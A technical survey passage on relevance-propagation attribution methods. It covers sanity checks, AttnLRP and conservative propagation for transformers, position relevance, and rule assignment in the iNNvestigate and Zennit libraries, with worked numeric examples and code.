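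To test their account against the rank-1 explanation, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero. The maps changed far more than under randomisation, although they read the rank-1 theory as predicting no change. But zeroing weights can create columns of zeros or neurons that share no inputs, cases the theorem excludes. The experiment shows that the maps respond to some changes in the upper layers, but it does not refute the theorem.

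Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' point about large activations by starting the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10% of a layer's nonzero activations. The maps differed when the pass started from lower layers but not from higher ones, so activation size cannot fully explain the stable maps. Rank-1 convergence predicts the same result for the z+ rule, because the starting vector stops mattering after enough layers. The two theories are compatible because alignment describes what the stable pattern looks like, while the matrix product explains why it is stable for z+.

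Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these maps as the input information a network uses rather than as scores for individual pixels. They fed Guided Backprop maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as images. When the map alone largely preserved the original decision, that decision was more likely to be correct. The maps could therefore help assess whether a decision is reliable, even though they do not distinguish between classes.

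### Comparing paths as well as maps

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations themselves. It describes them as a game in which two players move from the output towards the input, and assigns a probability to every path.

For the gradient, the probability of moving to a neuron is proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the other player, and a path stops at an inactive ReLU. Each step also multiplies the path's value by the sum of the absolute weights, which undoes the scaling needed to turn weights into probabilities. The running example has these paths:

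| Path from y | Probability | Value at the input | Player at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, x₁ | 1/12 | 1 | second |
| h₁, x₂ | 1/12 | 1 | first |
| h₂, x₁ | 1/6 | 2 | first |
| h₂, x₂ | 1/6 | 2 | first |
| h₃, stop | 1/2 | none | none |

Subtracting the second player's values from the first player's gives the gradient, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂.

A second game gives the αβ rule. Its paths follow positive or negative contributions with probability proportional to their size, and α and β weight the two kinds. For z+, every path in the example goes from y to h₂, then two thirds go to x₁ and one third to x₂. Multiplying these fractions by the output, 5, gives the map (10/3, 5/3). The paper proves the equivalence for the whole αβ family in ReLU networks, whereas Deep Taylor derives only the z+ case.

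Because each calculation is now a probability distribution, the paper can compare two networks with the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ √(P_A·P_B)),

where P_A and P_B are a path's probabilities in the two networks and the sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

Two networks can have the same map and a distance of 1 between them. Suppose two hidden units each pass two thirds of their relevance to x₁ and one third to x₂. If one network sends all its relevance through the first unit and the other sends it all through the second, the maps are identical, but no path carries relevance in both networks.

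The paper applied cascading randomisation to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In both games, the path distance rose sharply at the first random layer and then stayed near its value for a fully random network. The maps retained more structure. In ViT-B/16, the αβ maps for the trained and fully random networks had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value, the highest of any method tested. The path distance does not correct these maps, which the paper says still fail the test.

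A large path distance does not prove that two networks behave differently, either. Swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the function and the map unchanged, but it can move every path and raise the distance to 1. Random weights could also produce a large distance by changing which hidden unit does what.

Comparing different images in one network avoids this problem, since the hidden units stay in place. In each of the three networks, the distances from at least one of the two games separated same-class pairs of images from different-class pairs. This is better evidence than the jump under randomisation that the paths contain information about the class.

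## Transformers: rules for attention and layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain two operations that the rules for weighted sums do not cover. Those rules assume that one factor in every product is a fixed weight. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides a vector by a statistic of the same vector. A program can merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, but merging cannot make either of these operations linear.

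### What the two operations compute

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies the token vectors by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. For a token with query q, the head then computes

z_i = q·k_i / √d,  a = softmax(z),  o = Σ_i a_i·v_i,

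where k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i and d is the length of a key. The score z_i measures how well a key matches the query. The softmax, which also gives classifiers their probabilities, turns the scores into attention weights a_i that add up to one, and the output o is the weighted average of the values.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

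y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + δ),

where δ is a small constant. A learned scale and shift usually follow. RMSNorm, a common variant in language models, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

### How gradient × input fails

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens equal scores of 1, so both attention weights are 0.5. If the tokens' values are 4 and 0, the output is 0.5·4 + 0.5·0 = 2, and its relevance is also 2. The basic LRP rule would assign all of this relevance to the first token's value if the attention weights were fixed parameters, or to that token's attention weight if the values were fixed. But both depend on the input, and applying the rule to each in turn assigns a total of 4. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ε rule doubles the relevance in this way for any product of two matrices of activations.

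Gradient × input also gives 2 to each factor, but the softmax below changes the total again. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the net error for a whole head. If the scores and token vectors both have a weighted mean of zero, the error depends on their covariance under the attention weights. In the example, the scores are equal, so their covariance with the token vectors is zero and the errors cancel. In a trained head, the scores are computed from the tokens, so some covariance is likely.

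Normalisation causes a more severe failure. Doubling every entry of x leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of x is almost zero. Summing gradient × input over the entries of x gives exactly this derivative. Ali and colleagues show that a normalisation layer preserves a fraction 1 − var(x)/(var(x) + δ) of the relevance, which is about one millionth when the variance is 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

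The cause is easy to see in a step that divides a vector by its length, as RMSNorm does up to a constant factor. This step turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the explained output is the first entry, 0.6, gradient × input gives 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. The negative score is informative, because raising the second input makes the vector longer and so lowers the first output. But the two scores cancel, so the total passed to the layers below is 0 instead of 0.6.

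### Detaching the weights and the divisor

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating part of each operation as a constant in the backward pass. In attention, they detach the weights a_i, so the head becomes a linear layer that maps values to outputs. In layer normalisation, they detach the divisor, so the layer only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant. The basic LRP rule then applies to both. Later papers call the method conservative propagation or CP-LRP.

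The code adds a detach call at each of these places and then runs gradient × input on the modified network. This takes no longer than before and needs no explicit LRP rules. In the normalisation example, detaching gives (0.6, 0). The total is now correct, but the map no longer shows that the second input reduced the first output.

In the attention example, detaching assigns the whole 2 to the value of the first token. The query, keys and scores receive nothing, so a map made this way cannot show why the head attended to a particular token.

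Ali and colleagues checked conservation on a sentiment classifier and on a graph transformer for handwritten digits. The scores added up to roughly the network's output with detaching but not with plain gradient × input, where the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output. They attribute the small errors that remained with detaching to biases, but activation functions may also contribute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the feed-forward blocks (the dense layers between the attention layers). Plain gradients through a GELU do not conserve relevance.

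To test the maps, they started from an empty input, restored the most relevant tokens or graph nodes first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Tweet emotions | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
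| Normalisation detached | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both detached | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule, and normalisation is also the source of the larger error in the theoretical analysis. Detaching only the attention weights made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. A second test removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the network's output. On SST-2, this change was 1.78 with only the normalisation detached and 1.56 with the attention weights detached as well, so the attention rule helps once the normalisation rule is in place.

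### AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP keeps the treatment of normalisation but propagates relevance into the attention weights. This requires rules for products and the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues derive both from Taylor expansions, just as Deep Taylor derives its rules for neurons.

**Products.** Let f be the product of N factors. The derivative with respect to one factor is the product of the others, so multiplying it by that factor gives f. The first-order terms therefore add up to N·f, and a constant of −(N − 1)·f brings the total back to f. Sharing this constant equally leaves each factor with f/N, or 1/N of the relevance. Shapley values with a reference of zero give the same answer, since setting any factor to zero makes the product zero.

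An entry of the attention output is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the summands with the ε rule and then halves each share. For output o_p = Σ_i a_i·v_ip with relevance R_p, the attention weight a_i receives

Σ_p a_i·v_ip·R_p / (2·o_p + ε),

and the value v_ip receives the corresponding single term. In the example, the first token's attention weight and value each receive 1. The same rule later divides the relevance of a score between the query and the key.

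**Softmax.** The derivative of a_j with respect to z_i is a_i(1 − a_i) if i = j and −a_i·a_j otherwise. Multiplying by z_i and by R_j/a_j, and then adding over j, gives

R(z_i) = z_i·(R_i − a_i·Σ_j R_j),

where R_j is the relevance of attention weight a_j. The expansion also has a constant term, which absorbs whatever is left over. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because a softmax with N inputs returns 1/N even when all of them are zero, much like a layer with a bias.

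In the example, the attention weights have relevances of 1 and 0, so the scores receive 1·(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and 1·(0 − 0.5) = −0.5. The constant absorbs the remaining 1. If the key and value of each token come from its vector without biases, the methods compare as follows:

| Relevance of | Gradient × input | Detaching | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token's value | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First token's attention weight | 2 | 0 | 1 |
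| The two scores | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| The two tokens, through values and keys | 3 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 1.25 and −0.25 |

Removing the second token would raise the first token's attention weight to 1 and the output to 4. The second token lowers the output by taking attention weight from the first, even though its value is zero. AttnLRP gives the second token a negative score, while detaching the attention weights gives it a score of zero.

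Detaching suits a user who wants to know how much each token's content contributed, given where the head attended. AttnLRP suits a user who also wants to know which tokens directed the attention, but it gives content smaller scores. Only 1 of the 2 units of relevance in the example reaches the tokens, so AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance across the softmax.

Earlier LRP variants for transformers enforced conservation at the softmax, either by passing relevance from each attention weight straight to its score or by sharing the constant term equally among the scores. Both methods can give relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the next backward step divides by that score, so the result becomes extremely large. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 2, relevances reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, whereas those from AttnLRP and detaching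 stayed between −4 and 4.

**Normalisation.** Achtibat and colleagues also derive the detached divisor from a Taylor expansion around zero, but this derivation is weaker than the other two. At zero the divisor is √δ, so with δ = 10⁻⁶ the slope is about 1,000, compared with about 1 for a real input with variance 1. The expansion therefore does not approximate the layer near the input, and the rule follows mainly from the decision to assign the constant term to the only input with a nonzero slope. The better argument for the rule is that it conserves relevance and did well in Ali and colleagues' tests.

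### Both methods as small changes to the forward code

AttnLRP looks more complicated than detaching, but it can also run as a modified gradient. If each relevance is an activation times a factor, as in the LRP section, the softmax rule becomes the ordinary softmax derivative. The product rule is half the ordinary derivative. In simplified form, the two versions of an attention head are:

```
# detaching
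o = detach(softmax(z)) @ v

# AttnLRP
p = softmax(z) @ v
o = 0.5 * p + detach(0.5 * p)     # same value, half the gradient
```

AttnLRP treats the query-key product the same way as p. It also replaces the derivative of each activation function with the ratio f(z)/z. Both methods detach the divisor in the normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP in this form, as the input times a modified gradient from a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues' own library, LXT, also has a version that computes the rules explicitly, but its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, describes that version as slow.

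The matching condition is harder to satisfy in a transformer than in a convolutional network. The softmax and the two matrix products are often function calls inside one attention module, so a condition on module types cannot select them separately. The user has to rewrite the module's forward code for each model family or use software that matches single operations, such as the DynamicLRP method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025). Another problem is that fast implementations of attention do not expose the attention weights, so Achtibat and colleagues avoided one of them, FlashAttention, in their benchmark.

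LRP is also limited by memory, because it must keep or recompute the activations, while an occlusion-style method stores little. A machine with four 40-gigabyte GPUs ran out of memory when explaining a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model with 4,096 tokens, even when the program recomputed part of the forward pass.

### The grouping of a product

The product rule depends on how the program groups its multiplications. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the example 2·3·4 = 24:

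| Computation | Relevance of 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6, 6, 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12, 6, 6 |
| One part with three factors | 8, 8, 8 |

The last row follows from Achtibat and colleagues' general formula and gives each factor the same amount. Gradient × input also gives the factors equal amounts under every grouping, but each gets 24, for a total of 72.

Some transformers omit the softmax to save time. The program can then start by multiplying either queries by keys or keys by values, and the output is the same. You et al. trained such a network on small images of handwritten digits and applied AttnLRP to both versions. The maps had a correlation of only 0.79, although the two versions shared all their weights. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this regrouping, so the finding matters most for models without a softmax and for other chains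 of products.

You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single parts, as canonization does for batch normalisation, but do not develop a rule for this.

### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with detaching in three families of language model. For LLaMA 2, they replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used questions whose answers appear in a given text, and counted how often the most relevant token was part of the answer. Higher is better for both measures.

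Two of these models contain further products. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply the outputs of two dense layers after applying an activation function to one of them. Mixtral also multiplies the outputs of several alternative blocks, called experts, by softmax weights. Ali and colleagues had not discussed these cases, so Achtibat and colleagues extended detaching to them by holding the gates and the expert weights constant. They then switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

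| Layers with AttnLRP rules | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | LLaMA 2, IMDB | Mixtral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (detaching) | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 9.49 | 2.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gates | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.78 | no gates |
| Attention, gates and experts | no experts | no experts | 0.96 | no experts |

AttnLRP improved every result, but more than half of the improvement in Mixtral came from outside attention. The product rule seems to matter wherever a model multiplies activations. Gradient × input scored only 0.18 and 0.12 on the two LLaMA 2 tests. A method that combines attention weights with their gradients did much better, scoring 9.79 on Wikipedia and 0.94 on Flan-T5, where it equalled AttnLRP.

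You and colleagues reached a different conclusion with another test. They removed one token at a time from the input of BERT, an older language model, and correlated the change in output with each method's scores. On SST film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for detaching and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, where the reviews are longer, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

They also removed tokens cumulatively, in a test similar to Achtibat and colleagues'. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST, with an area of 0.83 against 0.79, and detaching did better on IMDB, with 6.75 against 6.36. The ranking therefore depends on the dataset and on whether tokens are removed individually or cumulatively.

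When You et al. switched single layers of BERT from AttnLRP to detaching, agreement with single-token removal rose most in the middle and later layers. They attribute the difference to the softmax rule. One reason they give is that scores can be large even when they are nearly equal, so removing a token has a big effect that local slopes do not reveal. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the softmax, because detaching also doubles the share of relevance that goes to the values.

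For language models with gates or experts, AttnLRP has the stronger evidence. For BERT-like models, detaching is simpler and sometimes matches the effect of removing a token more closely.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons, including those in the query and key layers, which receive none with detaching. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Phi-1.5, a small language model, using a sentence about where ice bears live that the model completed with "Arctic". When they switched off a relevant neuron that responds to cold places and amplified one that responds to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The example shows that ranking neurons by relevance can find ones that affect the output, but it covers only one prompt and does not compare AttnLRP with detaching.

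*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to change what a model writes. At each step, the method adjusts the keys and values so that more relevance falls on the image or audio tokens, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions. It raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, from 79.83% to 87.89% on yes/no questions about objects in photographs. The share of the model's image captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also covered fewer of the objects that were present. The method needs a lot of computation because it differentiates the relevance calculation itself. The results suggest that relevance on the image tokens is related to how the model uses them, but Allouche and Keshet did not test whether detaching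 would work as well.

### Tests on vision transformers

In vision transformers, the rule for the dense layers matters more than the choice between detaching and AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε rule gave noisy maps in these models, unlike in language models. Their solution was a composite with the γ rule in the convolution (γ = 0.25) and in the dense layers outside attention (γ = 0.05), and the ε rule in the dense layers inside attention. The table shows the area between the two pixel-removal curves on ImageNet:

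| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaching, ε rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Detaching, γ composite | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ composite | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Changing the rule in the dense layers raised the ViT-B-16 score by 3.53, while propagating relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in these models when speed matters.

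*Playing the Network Backward* compared more methods on ViT-B/16, using 565 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. Its own method, a variant of the αβ rule based on the game framework, holds the attention weights fixed and treats the attention product and the value layer as one part. It scored 0.711 for localisation, while AttnLRP and the γ rule both scored 0.644. Replacing only the attention rule with a plain gradient lowered the method's score to 0.624.

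This is a measured example of a failed match. A program that finds every dense layer but misses the attention block would still return a map, but in this case the best method would have dropped below both LRP baselines. The drop was measured in one configuration, which the researchers had selected for localisation, so its size may differ for other settings. The drop is also not evidence against AttnLRP, which halves the gradient at each product.

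The ranking changed when the test removed pixels. After 20% of the removals, the measure (lower is better) was 6.43 for AttnLRP, 6.64 for the γ rule and 7.48 for the 0.711 method. A sharper focus on the object can leave out surroundings that the network uses.

DAVE, a 2026 method by Wróbel and colleagues, also holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, according to *Playing the Network Backward*. Its main addition is averaging maps over transformed copies of the image, which reduces the grid pattern caused by cutting the image into patches but does not change the backward mapping for each part of the network. When *Playing the Network Backward* added such averaging to its own method, with 50 copies and slightly different settings, localisation changed from 0.711 to 0.698 and the time per image rose from 0.17 to 8.66 seconds.

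### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods gave this information no relevance of its own, and redefines the input as pairs of tokens and positions.

Older transformers add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. The ε rule can divide the relevance of this sum between the two vectors. If an entry of the sum is 3 from the token plus 1 from the position, and has a relevance of 4, the token receives 3 and the position 1. A map that keeps only the token's share loses the position's 1. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss by treating the sum as the input, which assigns the position's share to the token.

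Many newer language models, including the LLaMA family, encode position by rotating the queries and keys by angles that depend on it. AttnLRP normally treats the rotation as a linear layer with fixed weights, so the rotation receives no relevance. Bakish and colleagues treat it as a second factor and apply the product rule, which gives it half the relevance of each rotated query and key. This works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, which it doesn't when the attention weights are detached.

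They collect the position's relevance separately in every layer, then add only the positive entries for the token and its positions. Their rules conserve relevance, but dropping the negative entries does not, so the final scores no longer add up to the output.

On LLaMA 2 with IMDB reviews, restoring the most relevant tokens first gave an area of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, the area was 0.377, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP, and position relevance alone reached 0.374. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the two methods differed by only 0.003.

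A large part of the gain comes from how the scores are added up. Without separate sums of the positive entries for each layer, the LLaMA 2 result fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. A fair test of the position rules would add up AttnLRP's token scores in the same way.

The position rules gave mixed results on DeiT, a family of vision transformers. In all three model sizes, removing the least relevant patches first lowered accuracy less with the position rules than with AttnLRP, and their maps matched the objects' outlines slightly better. Removing the most relevant patches first, a test in which a faster fall in accuracy is better, favoured AttnLRP in half of the comparisons. In the smallest model, the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class was 2.80 with AttnLRP and 3.58 with the position rules. The position rules therefore seem better at highlighting the whole object than at finding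 the few patches that matter most.

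## iNNvestigate and Zennit: assigning rules to layers

Each backward mapping covers only one part of a network, so to produce an attribution map, a program has to find the parts, choose a mapping for each and run the mappings in the right order. The iNNvestigate library does this for Keras models, and Zennit does for PyTorch models. iNNvestigate builds its own backward pass, while Zennit alters the one that PyTorch uses to compute gradients.

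### Algorithm and backend

Alber divides the code of a propagation method into two parts. The algorithm supplies the backward mappings and the conditions for applying them. The backend does the work common to all propagation methods: it reads the network's structure, matches mappings to layers, orders the layers and runs the backward pass. A new method therefore needs only a few lines of code.

The backend represents the network as a directed acyclic graph, with each layer as a node, because many networks branch and a simple list of layers could not describe them. Alber considers it unnecessary in many cases to split layers into smaller operations, such as the multiplication and addition inside a dense layer. A node can also stand for several layers, such as a convolution merged with its batch normalisation.

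Every mapping has the same form:

```
def backward_mapping(inputs, outputs, arrived, state):
    ...
    return values_for_inputs
```

The arguments `inputs`, `outputs` and `arrived` are lists, since a layer can have several inputs or outputs. The last argument, `state`, holds information such as the layer object, which gives a rule access to the weights.

The returned values must match the inputs in number and shape. Alber's listing ends with a test for this, but it compares the outputs with the arrived values a second time, so a mapping that returned arrays of the wrong shape would pass. The correct test compares the returned list with `inputs`.

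### Two ways of matching

A program can assign a mapping to a type of layer before or while it builds the network, either by extending the layer's class or by replacing its gradient. Ancona and colleagues, for example, overrode the derivative of the activation function. This is easy to implement because the framework's gradient computation handles the rest of the backward pass.

The other approach starts from the finished network and tests conditions on each node. iNNvestigate works this way. It takes more code, but Alber lists several advantages:

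- The code that builds the model does not need to know about the explanation method.
- The program can rewrite the network first, for example by merging batch normalisation.
- Several explanation methods can share one forward pass.
- A condition can examine the whole network. Deep Taylor needs this, because its rule for a layer depends on whether the layer reads the pixels.
- The program can efficiently compute gradients of the explanation itself.

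### The backward traversal

In a network without branches, the backend can go through the layers in reverse and pass each result to the layer before. In a branching network, several later layers may use the same tensor (an array of values) and each passes back a result, so the backend has more to keep track of.

The backend first finds a topological order, in which every layer comes after the layers whose outputs it uses. Going through this order in reverse ensures that everything has arrived at a layer's outputs before its mapping runs. In simplified form, the traversal is:

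```
arrived = {output: [start_value]}

for layer, inputs, outputs in reversed(topological_order):
    values = [sum(arrived[t]) for t in outputs]
    results = mapping[layer](inputs, outputs, values, state)
    for t, r in zip(inputs, results):
        if t in arrived:
            arrived[t].append(r)      # another layer also used t
        else:
            arrived[t] = [r]          # first value for t

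attribution = sum(arrived[model_input])
```

Alber's printed listing swaps the two branches of the `if` statement, so it fails at the first layer by appending to a list that does not exist yet. It also stores the starting value without putting it in a list, and it omits the final sum.

A small change to the running example gives it a skip connection, which carries a tensor past one or more layers and adds it back later. Remove h₃ and add the input to the two remaining hidden units: v₁ = x₁ + h₁ and v₂ = x₂ + h₂. The output is y = −v₁ + 2v₂. For x = (2, 1), the hidden values are still (1, 3), so v = (3, 4) and y = 5. The table traces the basic LRP rule through this network:

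| Part | Relevance that arrives | Relevance it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 5 | (−3, 8) to v |
| Addition | (−3, 8) | (−2, 2) to x and (−1, 6) to h |
| Hidden layer | (−1, 6) | (2, 3) to x |
| Sum at the input | (−2, 2) and (2, 3) | (0, 5) |

The addition divides relevance in proportion to the two values it added. For example, v₁ = 2 + 1 has a relevance of −3, so x₁ receives −2 and h₁ receives −1. The final map is correct because y simplifies to 5x₂ near this input.

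If the program overwrote the first value at x instead of keeping both, it would return (2, 3). This wrong map also adds up to 5, because the lost values, −2 and 2, cancel. At x = (3, 1) they no longer cancel, and the same mistake gives a total of 6 for an output of 5. A conservation test should therefore use several inputs.

The backend adds the arriving values before it applies the mapping. The order doesn't affect LRP rules, which are linear in the arriving relevance, but it does affect Guided Backprop. If 3 and −2 arrive at an active ReLU, adding them first gives 1, while clipping each at zero before adding gives 3.

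### Speed and upkeep of iNNvestigate

Alber measured the speed of this design in 2019 by using iNNvestigate to explain VGG-16's predictions for 512 images. The test compared iNNvestigate with an earlier library, the Caffe version of the LRP Toolbox, on Deconvnet, the ε rule and an LRP composite. iNNvestigate was up to 29 times faster when both libraries ran on the same CPUs. It was up to 510 times faster when it ran on a GPU and the Toolbox ran on CPUs, but that figure reflects the difference in hardware as well as software. Setup took up to three times as long because iNNvestigate first has to compile a graph, but Alber found that the time saved in analysing a few images made up for this.

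The benchmark is little help in choosing a library today. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, note that the LRP Toolbox is no longer actively maintained and that Caffe reached end of life in 2018. iNNvestigate is ageing too. Ecosyste.ms' repository record, *innvestigate*, lists no commits in the year before its last check. The library's instructions also require users to turn off eager execution, the mode in which TensorFlow 2 runs each operation immediately.

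In the paper that presents Zennit, Anders and colleagues say that custom rules take significant effort in iNNvestigate. They do not measure it, and Alber's interface needs only a function and a condition. But three of the five authors also worked on iNNvestigate, so they know both designs well.

### How Zennit replaces the gradient

Like Captum, Zennit attaches hooks to PyTorch modules. Anders and colleagues describe the mechanism, which works as follows for the hidden layer of the original running example with the basic rule:

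1. Before the layer runs, Zennit inserts a function that returns its input unchanged, and attaches a backward hook to this function.
2. After the layer runs, Zennit attaches a second backward hook to the layer's output.
3. In the backward pass, the hook on the output stores the arriving relevance, (−1, 6, 0).
4. PyTorch computes its ordinary gradient step by multiplying these values by the weights, which gives (5, 7).
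5. The hook on the inserted function applies the LRP rule to the stored relevance and replaces (5, 7) with (2, 3).

PyTorch then passes (2, 3) on as if it were a gradient. It also orders the operations and adds up values where the network branches, so Zennit needs no traversal code. Like iNNvestigate, Zennit matches rules to a finished model. But its hooks must be in place before the forward pass, so two composites cannot share a forward pass, though they could in Alber's design.

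A custom rule needs the same information in both libraries, as Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* shows:

| Information | iNNvestigate | Zennit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's input and output | Arguments of the mapping | Available in the forward hook, which can store them |
| Arriving values | Argument of the mapping | `grad_output` |
| Layer object | In `state` | `module` |
| Ordinary gradient | The mapping computes it | `grad_input` |

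For LRP, Zennit provides a general rule called `BasicHook`. It makes one or more copies of the four-step LRP computation, lets the programmer modify the inputs, weights and outputs of each copy, and adds up the results. With no modifications, `BasicHook` is the ε rule.

Zennit's z+ rule uses two copies of the layer, one for positive inputs with positive weights and one for negative inputs with negative weights. It therefore also works at the pixels, where a single copy with clipped weights fails.

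Since Zennit changes the gradient, users can combine a composite with other gradient-based methods. With a composite, SmoothGrad averages LRP maps over noisy copies of the input instead of ordinary gradients. Combining a composite with Integrated Gradients makes less sense, because LRP maps already include a multiplication by the input.

### The starting value

The code example in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, starts the backward pass with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Gradient calculations usually start this way, but LRP normally starts with the class score. In the running example, starting with 1 means the basic rule gives (0.4, 0.6) instead of (2, 3), and the map adds up to 1.

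Starting the backward pass from 1 instead of the class score changes the scale of the contributions, and also flips their signs if the score is negative. At x = (2, −1.5), the output is −2.5, to which h₁ contributes −3.5 and h₂ contributes 1. The basic rule returns these two contributions when it starts from −2.5. When it starts from 1, it gives 1.4 to h₁ and −0.4 to h₂, so h₁ appears to support the score it lowered. Passing the class score as the starting value avoids this.

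The same example creates a VGG-16 network and leaves it in training mode, the PyTorch default. In this mode, the network randomly turns off some units and normalises with statistics from the current batch. This is harmless in a demonstration on random data, but a real analysis needs a call to `model.eval()` first.

### Composites

A Zennit composite is a function from a module to a rule. It receives the module, its name and a dictionary for keeping notes between calls, and returns a rule or `None`. Zennit calls it for every module and gives each matching layer its own copy of the rule. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* writes the composite EpsilonPlus as a list of types and rules:

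```
layer_map = [
    (Activation,  Pass()),      # pass relevance on unchanged
    (AvgPool,     Norm()),      # share in proportion to the inputs
    (Convolution, ZPlus()),
    (Linear,      Epsilon()),   # dense layers only
]
```

According to Zennit's *Attribution of Neural Networks using PyTorch*, this composite corresponds to PresetA, a ready-made configuration in iNNvestigate. Other composites match modules by name or give a special rule to the first layer. For example, EpsilonGammaBox uses the bounded rule in the first layer, the γ rule in the later convolutions and the ε rule in the dense layers.

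Zennit identifies the first layer by the order in which the programmer assigned the modules, as Zennit's *Writing Custom Composites* explains. This can differ from the order in which the network runs them. The special rule also applies only once, so in a network with two image inputs, only one input layer gets it. Matching layers by name avoids both problems. The documentation recommends names over layer numbers when a composite is for one specific model.

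### When several conditions match

Zennit assigns each layer the rule from the first entry that matches it. A composite that combines names and types checks the names first, and one that combines several composites checks them in the order listed. When a user adds entries to a built-in composite, Zennit puts them at the front, so they override the defaults.

The order of entries matters because layer types can overlap. Zennit's `Linear` type includes convolutions, while PyTorch's `Linear` class covers only dense layers. If an entry that assigns the ε rule to Zennit's `Linear` comes before the entry that assigns the z+ rule to convolutions, every convolution gets the ε rule.

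Alber does not specify which mapping iNNvestigate uses when a layer meets two conditions. This does not arise in the chapter's LRP example because no layer is both dense and convolutional. Users can avoid the ambiguity by writing conditions that exclude each other, such as "a convolution that reads the pixels" and "a convolution that does not".

### When no condition matches

Both libraries fall back on the ordinary gradient. For some operations, this is also the right LRP rule. In max-pooling, for example, it sends all the relevance to the largest input. Zennit lists padding, concatenation, cropping and indexing as other safe cases.

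The fallback is wrong for a layer with weights. If the composite assigns no rule to the hidden layer of the running example, Zennit leaves the value from step 4 in place and returns (5, 7). This map has the right shape, but its values add up to 12 instead of 5.

An addition without a rule doubles the relevance, because its derivative is 1 for both inputs and each receives the full amount. In the skip-connection example, x and h would both receive (−3, 8), and the map would be about (−3.67, 13.67), with a total of 10. ResNet-50 has 16 such additions, so if everything else conserved relevance, the total at the input would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the starting value. Alber's two-condition LRP example has no rule for additions either, so it needs a third condition to handle a ResNet.

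Neither fallback stops the program. Zennit's *Issues* includes a request from June 2022 to warn users when the library falls back on the gradient.

### Canonizers

Composites can only match modules, but the additions in PyTorch's standard ResNet are plain `+` operations. Zennit handles them with canonizers, which temporarily rewrite the model before the composite assigns its rules. The ResNet canonizer replaces each `+` with a `Sum` module. The built-in LRP composites then assign this module the `Norm` rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the values added, as in the trace above.

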